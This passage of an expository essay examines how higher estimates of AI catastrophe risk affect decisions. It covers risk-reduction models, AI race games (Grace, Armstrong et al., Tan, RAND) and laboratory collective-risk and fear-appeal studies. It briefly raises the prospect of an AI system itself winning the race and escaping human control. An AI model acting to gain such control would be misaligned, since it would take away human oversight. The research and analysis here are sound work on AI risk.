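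Whether a higher risk weakens the case for action can depend on either how long the danger lasts or what effect the effort has. The value of an effort here means the expected value of the future it saves.

| When the danger comes | What the effort does | How a higher estimate changes the effort's value |
|---|---|---|
| One period, then safety | Removes a fixed number of percentage points | No change |
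| One period, then safety | Removes a fixed share of the risk | Raises it |
| One period, then safety | Lowers the log-odds by 1 | Raises it up to 62%, then lowers it |
| Every century | Removes a fixed share of this century's risk | No change |
| Every century | Removes a fixed number of points from this century's risk | Lowers it |
| Every century | Removes a fixed share of the risk in all centuries | Lowers it |
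| Every century | Brings the risk down to the same low level for good | Raises it |

If the danger lasts several centuries but eventually ends, a higher risk can either strengthen or weaken the case for action, depending on how high the risk is. For example, if the danger lasts five centuries, removing a fixed share of this century's risk becomes more valuable as the risk per century rises to about 20%, and less valuable as it rises further.

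It isn't clear which row describes AI. The upper half of the table fits the view that there will be one dangerous transition, after which well-designed systems keep the peace, while the lower half fits the view that every new generation of AI brings its own chance of disaster. In the lower half, a high estimate is often a reason to do less, but the last row is an exception. Growiec and Prettner consider AI whose danger keeps growing as people get richer, and in their baseline the planner never builds it. A high, continuing risk can make small reductions nearly worthless and still be a strong reason not to take on the risk at all.

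## Theory for rivals: races and the argument that someone will build it anyway

The planner in the previous section could refuse to build a dangerous system and know that nobody else would build it. A company or a government can't count on that. Several heads of AI companies have defended their own work on the grounds that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. Their argument is easiest to judge in numbered steps:

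1. My system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.
2. My rival is less careful, and its system has a 15% chance.
3. If I stop, my rival builds its system with probability q.
4. If I go ahead, my system comes first and my rival's adds no further risk.
5. The risk is therefore 10% if I go ahead and 15% × q if I stop.
6. I should choose whichever risk is lower.

Stopping lowers the risk only if 0.15 × q is less than 0.10, which means q is below two-thirds. A developer who thinks its rival is 80% likely to continue faces a 12% risk if it stops and 10% if it goes ahead, so it would build the system even if it wanted only to prevent a catastrophe.

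The break-even value of q is the developer's own risk divided by its rival's. If better evidence doubled both estimates, to 20% and 30%, the break-even value would still be two-thirds, so the developer could accept the higher estimates and reach the same decision. If the developer is certain that its rival will build, the higher estimates strengthen the case for going ahead, because that would avoid 10 percentage points of risk instead of 5.

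### What happens when everyone accepts the argument

Suppose six companies all reason this way. Each puts its own risk at 10% and everyone else's at 15%, and gives each rival an independent 20% chance of building. The chance that at least one of the five rivals builds is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2%, just over the two-thirds threshold. So all six go ahead, although each thought that any given rival would probably stop. The true value of q is now 1, and each company can point to the other five as proof that it was right. If they had given one another a 19% chance instead, the figure would have been 65.1%, and all six would have stopped.

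The six companies can't all be safer than the other five. If a company's system is really as dangerous as its rivals', the break-even value of q rises to 1, and stopping never increases the risk. Accurate estimates of comparative safety would therefore undermine the argument for most companies, even though accurate estimates of the overall danger might not.

Step 4 is also doubtful. A rival may well build its own system after mine, and then the world faces both risks. If the two risks are independent and the rival follows with probability r, going ahead carries a total risk of 10% + (90% × 15% × r). This exceeds 15% once r is above about 37%, and stopping is then safer even if q is 1. The argument works best if the first system prevents all later ones, which is a strong assumption when many groups are developing the technology.

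### Are the payoffs those of a race?

Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers described earlier, thinks people are too quick to assume they are in a race. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she works through a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and one who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, in which case both players lose 10 units. The table shows one player's expected payoff.

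| Chance that building destroys everything | Neither builds | I build alone | Rival builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

If there is no risk of destruction, each player does better by building no matter what the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If destruction is certain, building is the worse choice whatever the rival does. If the risk is 50%, each player does best by copying the other, so the race is a coordination game. Both building and both waiting are then stable, but both players prefer that both wait.

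Grace's rules imply that the prisoner's dilemma lasts until the risk reaches 45%, and that above 90% nobody has a reason to build. She stresses that the payoffs are made up, so these percentages don't apply to real AI. But the game shows why a better estimate may or may not change behaviour. Raising the estimate from 10% to 40% has no effect, while raising it from 40% to 50% makes it possible for both players to hold back.

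*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that mutual restraint becomes stable when the chance of catastrophe exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from catastrophe. If the loss is 9 times the gain, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times the gain, the threshold is 1%. Many published estimates are that high. However, a reader commenting on the essay points out that W could be enormous for someone who thinks advanced AI is the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever.

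Grace returned to the subject in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), because people kept telling her that the companies were obviously racing. She agrees that they are, but argues that people can race when it isn't in their interest, just as they can play excellent chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She imagines several cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that another city will get its horse in first. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and the other cities' hurry doesn't show which. In a 2023 article for TIME, she made the related point that the AI itself might win an AI race.

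She also thinks people give up on coordination too early. She writes that researchers who were willing to attempt a perfectly safe superintelligence dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. They tended to picture a treaty that every country would be tempted to break, but countries often hold back from a technology without one. Very few have pursued human cloning or genetically modified babies, though either might make them more competitive, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. If only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is well placed to propose that both slow down. Her examples are useful, though cloning offers a country much less power over its rivals than advanced AI might.

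The best reply appears in Grace's own essay, in a conversation with unnamed friends. They say that if the other side is going to build powerful AI anyway, and there is any chance of surviving it, it matters a great deal who is in control afterwards, because the rival may have worse values, or may be more foolish and make its first ideas permanent. Doing safety research instead of racing might not help, because the rival may not use it. Hunter Ash, a proponent of racing quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds that a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce.

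Grace answers with a model in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, the rival puts everything into speed, and half of any safety work I do also benefits the rival. Putting everything into safety leaves me no chance of winning, but it is still my best choice because it gets the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more than a 50% chance of winning with an unsafe system. In terms of the original argument, my safety work might cut my rival's risk from 15% to 9%, and stopping would then be better even if q were 1. But the result depends on how much of the work the rival uses, and Grace claims only that the right speed isn't obvious.

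She also concedes that if you know your rival is racing by mistake, it may make no sense to hold back in the hope that it will too. I think this is the strongest part of the reply, because a rival that misjudges its own interests is just as dangerous as one that judges them correctly. Still, the reply needs evidence about what this particular rival would do and whether talking to it could change that. People often infer that q is high because they believe AI is a race, but Grace's games show that this inference can fail.

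The case for racing also assumes that the winner gains a lasting advantage. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, notes that Edison's lead in electricity gave no one lasting dominance, and that every developed country now has cars and computers. AI would be different if one system could improve itself so fast that a six-month lead became overwhelming overnight. But such a system would also leave its makers no time to correct mistakes, so people who expect this have the strongest reason both to race and to be afraid. The post still accepts that if cooperation fails, the second-best outcome is for the more careful side to win. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly argues that if superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, racing for it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the system.

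### How competition erodes safety

These simple games treat building as a yes-or-no choice. In practice, a developer can also go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off with n teams. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

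Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety falls to one-half and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%.

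Every team in this model knows exactly how its precautions affect the risk, so perfect calibration does not prevent a race to the bottom. But a worse disaster makes the teams more careful. If disaster became twice as bad relative to success, while losing to a rival stayed as bad as before, e would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the two teams would choose full safety.

### Why two models disagree about a shared catastrophe

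Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much darker conclusion. He imagines two countries, each deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy takes the whole prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it isn't safe, both countries suffer a loss D. Deployment costs I. The payoffs are therefore

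deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

wait while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. The country deploys whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

Suppose that π is 90%, I is 10 and D is 1,000. Each country is willing to deploy once the prize exceeds 10/0.9, or about 11. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds (10 + 100)/0.9, or about 122. When the prize is between 11 and 122, both countries rush to deploy a system that they expect to leave them worse off than if nobody deployed one. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If D doubles to 2,000, countries are still willing to deploy at about 11, but the region extends to about 233. Doubling the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 20% raises the smallest prize that triggers deployment only from 11.1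 to 12.5, and only because an unsafe system wins nothing.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the prospect of a larger catastrophe makes teams more cautious because each team chooses how much risk to add. In Tan's basic model, the danger is the same whichever country deploys, so a country can't reduce it by waiting.

If a country in Tan's model believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, the catastrophe no longer cancels out of its decision and instead favours going faster. The country gains an extra D × (difference in risk) from deploying first. With risks of 10% for its own system and 15% for its rival's, this "saviour premium" is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units. That exceeds the deployment cost, so the country would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. This is the argument from the start of the section with q set to 1. Tan infers that a "warning shot", a disaster that alarms everyone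 but leaves civilisation standing, could make such countries speed up.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that a large enough risk can make restraint stable. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with fewer precautions. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, below one-half.

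Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. If both keep to the baseline, each expects 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 84 − c, so it gains 24 in prize money and loses c. If c is 10, accelerating pays whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 40, accelerating against a restrained rival cuts a country's payoff from 60 to 44, so neither wants to be the first to speed up. In general, restraint becomes stable when

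c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

But if the rival accelerates, a country loses c whatever it does and gains 24 by accelerating too. The loss from catastrophe therefore cancels out of its choice, as it does in Tan's model.

So the two models agree about what happens when a rival is certain to go ahead. They differ because Abraham and colleagues also consider a rival who might hold back. Tan explains that their game is set before the race begins, whereas his is set during the race, when each side assumes the other will continue. We can connect the two models by adding q, the chance that one side deploys if the other waits, to Tan's formula. If neither side deploys, we count waiting as worth zero. The smallest prize that triggers deployment is then (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π.

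| Chance that the rival deploys if I wait | Smallest prize that triggers deployment, D = 1,000 | Smallest prize that triggers deployment, D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 | 11 |
| 90% | 22 | 33 |
| 50% | 67 | 122 |
| 0% | 122 | 233 |

A larger loss has no effect when q is exactly 1, but it deters deployment at every lower value. Even a 10% chance that the rival will wait doubles the smallest prize that triggers deployment when D is 1,000, and triples it when D is 2,000. Tan's result therefore holds only when a government is certain that its rival will deploy, and real governments are rarely that certain about one another.

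By the same calculation, a country in the game with two speeds should keep to the baseline when c is 40 if it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is below 40%. When c is 100, that threshold rises to 76%. A country with a higher estimate of the danger can therefore hold back even if it is more suspicious of its rival, provided that the rival shares the estimate. If the rival doesn't, it still has an incentive to accelerate, and the first country should expect this. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise ways for the United States and China to reach a shared view of the risk and verify each other's actions. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that including cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

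Tan prefers to change the payoffs. One proposal is for the winner to share the prize. In the example with D = 1,000, the country that comes second would have to receive about 48% of the prize to remove both countries' reason to deploy too early. Another proposal is to make developers put down a deposit, which they lose if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to correct the incentive fully. Tan admits nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still help. He also expects verification to help early in a race but not at the end, when a country that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system.

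### Knowing the danger and knowing one's rank

Rivals tend to become more careful when more accurate information raises their estimate of how dangerous the technology is. Information about who is ahead can make them either more or less careful.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, disaster is least likely when no team knows where it ranks. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, so that capability matters more than in the earlier example. If nobody knows any team's capability, both choose full safety. If each team knows only its own, the risk of disaster is 33%, because weak teams cut corners on safety to compensate. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk is 42%, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. But public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when they are private.

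This model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. If two states' scores differ by d, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's chance is 52% if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and over 99% if m is 50. Cutting corners is more tempting in a decisive race because a small gain in performance is more likely to win it.

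When capabilities become public, states that learn they are far behind compete less hard, while states that learn they are nearly level abandon safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and strong enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m, the measure of decisiveness, reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. They expect races to become more decisive as the technology matures and the remaining steps become clearer, so openness may help early but become dangerous near the end.

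They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information about who was ahead might have prevented much of this build-up. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and the government sped up a satellite programme it had neglected. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they were chosen to fit the model and don't test it.

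Information about the danger has a more consistent effect in the same model. As the average harm from a disaster rises, states choose at least as much safety as before, whether capabilities are unknown, private or public. But a state that dreads a disaster still takes fewer precautions against a rival that doesn't mind one than against a rival like itself.

Learning that a technology has become safer can lead to more danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that gradually learn how to use a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%,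 a state that is behind may wait. Above 20%, the leader may wait too, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker version. Cutting the risk of each attempt from just above 20% to just below 17% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall, because the states use the dangerous version more often. Below 17%, further improvements reduce the total risk, because the states already deploy their most powerful version every time.

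The draft also gives reasons to doubt that close races are the most dangerous. A state so far behind that it has little chance of winning tends to give up. One that is behind but still capable may gamble on an unsafe system if it badly wants to avoid losing. If it catches up, it may become more careful, because it can then get the same performance more safely. Telling a capable state that it is behind could make it more reckless, even if its estimate of the danger were accurate.

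## Laboratory games: how groups act when told the odds of disaster

The race models assume that people know the odds and follow their interests. Researchers can check this by giving a group some money, telling its members how likely they are to lose it, and letting them pay to prevent the loss. In most of these games, everyone starts with a perfectly calibrated estimate because the researchers set the odds.

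Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues introduced the standard version of the game in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). Each group had six students, who received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, with no refunds. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost the rest of their money with a probability they had known from the start. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

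| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Expected money left if everyone pays €20 | Expected money left if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

A higher stated risk made groups more careful, roughly in line with the precaution rule. At 10%, paying €20 to avoid an expected loss of €4 is a bad deal, so those groups were right not to aim for the target. At 50%, paying and not paying are equally good on average. Only the groups facing a 90% risk had a clear reason to pay, and half of them still failed to reach the target. Most of these missed it narrowly, which is the worst way to fail because they still faced nearly all the risk after paying almost the full amount.

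Those players couldn't discuss their plans. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a similar game in which players could propose a group target and make a non-binding pledge of their own share. Nine out of ten groups reached a known target of $120. The two experiments used different participants, so talking may not explain the whole difference. But Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which groups that could make pledges were much more likely to succeed than groups that couldn't.

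Games with stakes of around €40 can show how people respond to incentives when the odds are clear, but not whether people who feared for their lives would panic, look away or give up. Most players are students or online volunteers who decide alone and spend money the researchers have just given them. The head of an AI company, by contrast, has investors, employees and a reputation to think about, and can dispute the risk estimate. Larger stakes could make people more careful, or more tempted to leave the sacrifices to others.

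### When nobody knows how much is enough

The players in Milinski's game knew exactly how much money would make them safe, but people facing real dangers rarely know this. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when the exact amount is unknown, using 400 German students in groups of ten.

Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before choosing, the players announced a proposed group total and a personal pledge, neither of which was binding.

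When the threshold is known, this is a coordination game. If the other nine players each contribute 15 chips, the tenth must also contribute 15 to reach 150. Stopping after the ten cheap chips would save that player about €5 but lose them €15, so a player who trusts the others to contribute their share does better by contributing 15 too. Eight of the ten groups succeeded. In each of the two that failed, one person had contributed far less than they had pledged.

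Barrett and Dannenberg then made the size of the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20. All ten groups succeeded. Even a €10 loss was well worth avoiding, so the players didn't need to know the exact figure.

Uncertainty about the threshold had a very different effect. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine of the ten groups contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, seven groups had no chance and the other three had chances between 9% and 20%.

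Free riding explains the low contributions better than despair does. When the threshold was uncertain, players proposed an average group total of 166 chips, up from 152 when it was known, but their groups contributed only 77. About four-fifths of players contributed less than they had pledged. In a questionnaire, players described their proposals as a way to get others to contribute. Still, anyone who correctly guessed that the group would fall short of 100, the lowest possible threshold, could see that adding more chips would achieve nothing. An observer who saw only the contributions might take them for fatalism, although the group could have made itself completely safe by contributing 200.

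### The dividing line

How much uncertainty can a group tolerate? Suppose that the threshold could be anywhere in a range R chips wide, and that the group's total is already inside this range. One more chip then raises the chance of escaping a €15 loss by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the person who contributes it. An expensive chip costs that person €1 and pays back €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. Contributing it is therefore worthwhile only if

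15/R > 0.95, or R < 15.8.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared ranges on either side of this line, again with ten groups for each.

| Threshold | Value to the giver of one more chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept or exceeded their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15, if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
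| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 games, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. In the 140–160 games, just across the dividing line, every group suffered the loss. The results in the top and bottom rows match the 2012 figures exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

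The players with the 100–200 range were as well calibrated as everyone else. They knew that 150 chips would give them a 50% chance of avoiding disaster and that 200 would make them safe. But without a precise threshold, no individual's contribution made enough difference to be worth its cost to the person making it. Once the total had passed 100, each expensive chip was worth €0.20 to each of the ten players, or €2 to the group.

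For AI, the threshold might be the level of capability beyond which people can no longer control a system, or the amount of safety work needed. Nobody can locate either to within a few percent. But the dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss in this game were €150 instead of €15, the formula would put the line at about 158 chips, and even the 100–200 range would fall on the safe side. In theory, people who expect a much larger disaster can cooperate despite much more uncertainty about where it begins. The experiments varied only the uncertainty, so they didn't test whether people would do so.

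### Warnings that arrive midway

A threshold may become easier to locate as people approach it. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether such early warning restores cooperation, with 240 people from an Australian university in groups of six. The rules resembled Milinski's, except that a group that fell short always lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups initially knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. After five of the ten rounds, two sets of groups unexpectedly received a narrower range.

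| What the players knew about the threshold | Average group total | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, while the wide one had no reliable effect. The success rate rose from 30% to 70%, but with only ten groups in each condition, the rise could be due to chance.

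The groups that received the narrow warning could have made themselves completely safe by reaching $132, or $22 per person. Only two of the ten did. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which saved each person $2 but left a 50% chance of disaster. The warning seems to have given them a number to agree on, and they paid less attention to the risk that remained.

Early warnings may also reveal that a danger is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 online participants in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens, and the groups that would receive a warning were first told that the threshold was somewhere between 50 and 150. Halfway through, they learned that it was really between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155, and their contributions rose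 sharply. But only 28% of groups given the wider new range and 36% of those given the narrower one reached 150, compared with 28% of groups told from the beginning that the threshold was between 100 and 200.

Part of the problem was time. Five players can contribute at most 100 tokens in five rounds, so a group that had contributed less than 50 by the halfway point could no longer reach 150. But even among groups that knew from the start that the threshold was exactly 150, only 64% succeeded, while every group with a known threshold of 100 did. Avoiding disaster was worth less to the groups with the higher threshold because it took more tokens. A player who contributes a fair share of 30 tokens keeps 10, while one whose whole group contributes nothing still keeps 4. With a threshold of 100, a player who contributes a fair share keeps 20.

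The warned groups were more cautious, but not cautious enough. All the groups that received the narrower range passed the old expected threshold of 100, compared with 80% of groups that started with the same information and never received a warning. This difference was at the edge of statistical significance.

### An AI race with a stated risk

The players in these games share a loss and gain nothing by beating one another. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, instead paired online participants as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth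 £2, and tied players split it.

A player who won or tied then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The probability of this setback was a stated maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often people chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The 338 participants in the main regressions chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk.

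The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10%, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is significant in a simple comparison but not in the main regressions, which account for participants' backgrounds and partners' influence on each other. The researchers also recruited the three groups at different times. South Africans made up 69% of players in the 10% version, 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version, so the groups may have differed in more than the risk they faced.

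The study does not establish that people ignore risk when they race. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize and carries a setback risk of about 7% if the maximum risk is 60%, or 10% if it is 90%. A sensible player might treat those two risks alike. People who chose Unsafe more often faced a larger difference in risk, but the study could have missed a modest response to it.

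After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents' choices. In one of the main regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent had just done so. In the model they had preregistered for the gambling question, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

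The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often in some analyses, but the result depends on what the regression includes and on what both players did in the previous round. It is barely significant in one version and not significant in another. These findings were exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them. Every player also had a rival, so the study can't show how much more careful people would have been without one.

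Unlike an AI catastrophe, the setback could hit only a player who won or tied. A version in which one player's setback also ruined the other would be a closer test of the formal race models, where a catastrophe falls on everyone.

### Choosing among several ways to die

People can misuse correct probabilities even when they have no rivals and no temptation to free-ride. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent threats to humanity. For each threat, participants saw the chance of disaster and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that chance. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three disasters would happen.

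Since humanity has to survive every threat, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Suppose there are only two threats, with survival chances of 10% and 50%, and that spending the full budget on either one would raise the chance of surviving it by 30 percentage points.

| How the budget is spent | Chance of surviving both threats |
|---|---|
| All on the deadlier threat | 40% × 50% = 20% |
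| Split evenly | 25% × 65% = 16.25% |
| All on the other threat | 10% × 80% = 8% |

The best plan is to spend everything on the deadlier threat, because each percentage point gained there is multiplied by the better odds of surviving the other one. In general, the first priority is the threat with the lowest ratio of current survival chance to the amount the budget would add to that chance. A high estimate for one danger is therefore a reason to spend on it before other dangers that the same money would reduce by as many percentage points.

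Participants spent more where money would do more good, but they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. Describing the choices in terms of survival instead of disaster didn't help. Telling people how many times larger the budget would make each chance of survival didn't help either, and it confused many of them. In that version, 59% failed a check of attention and understanding, compared with about a third in the other versions.

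Participants received $3 regardless of how well they chose, so some may not have tried very hard. Elga and colleagues recommend repeating the study with policymakers. They also suggest that decision-makers would do better if they compared complete spending plans, each labelled with the total remaining risk, so they wouldn't have to combine the separate probabilities themselves.

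## Experiments with warnings about health, climate and AI

The players in these games learned the odds of disaster from the rules. Outside the laboratory, people mostly hear about dangers from articles, speeches and campaigns, many of which aim to frighten them. Surveys can show whether frightened people do more or less about a danger, but not whether fear is the reason. To find that out, researchers randomly assign people different messages and compare their responses. They have run hundreds of these experiments on health, and fewer on climate change and AI.

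### Fear and efficacy in health campaigns

A fear appeal is a message meant to frighten people into following its advice. Health campaigners have used fear appeals for decades and still disagree about whether they work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

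Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, is one explanation of how warnings could fail. When people see a serious threat, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If they doubt either, they try to control their fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that they may do this by avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or playing down the threat.

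This kind of denial isn't quite fatalism, since a fatalist may accept that the danger is large. But neither reduces the danger, so the theory gives another reason a higher estimate could lead to inaction when people see no remedy.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested this theory and many others by pooling 248 samples, which had 27,372 participants in total. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards the advice. A typical person who saw one ended up closer to the advice than about 61% of the comparison group. If the appeals had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

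| Type of fear appeal | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without an efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Stresses both severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Stresses personal risk only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
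| Stresses neither | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 17 |

An efficacy statement assures people that the advice works or that they can follow it. Fear appeals with an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of those without one, but those without one still worked on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of fear appeal that reliably backfired. Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison and the uncertainty is large. The health evidence therefore supports the theory's claim that efficacy helps, but not its claim that fear without efficacy usually leads to denial.

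This is reassuring, but it may not carry over to AI. People can read a warning with no efficacy statement and still believe that something would work. Smokers know without being told that they could quit, but someone who reads that AI may kill everyone has no such obvious remedy.

Some experiments varied efficacy directly, with more mixed results. In Wong and Cappella's experiment, which Tannenbaum and colleagues include, the warning had no effect when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81), with over 270 people in each comparison. Self and Rogers found effects of −0.55 at low efficacy and 0.64 at high efficacy, but with only 42 people in each comparison. Ordoñana and colleagues, however, found an effect of 0.59 without an efficacy message and 0.52 with one. The University of Waterloo's *5c. Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts the large meta-analysis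 with one from 2013, which covered only six studies and found that threat had a limited effect, and only when efficacy was high.

There is also less evidence about behaviour than about attitudes. Messages that stressed only the severity of a danger improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was unclear (interval −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that stressed both severity and personal risk did change behaviour (interval 0.24 to 0.63). A campaign that describes how terrible extinction would be, without persuading people that it could happen to them, might therefore change opinions more than behaviour. A believable probability could help persuade them.

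Vaccination research has the same weakness. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies, by Sato and Takasaki, measured behaviour. It found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

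### Gloom about the climate

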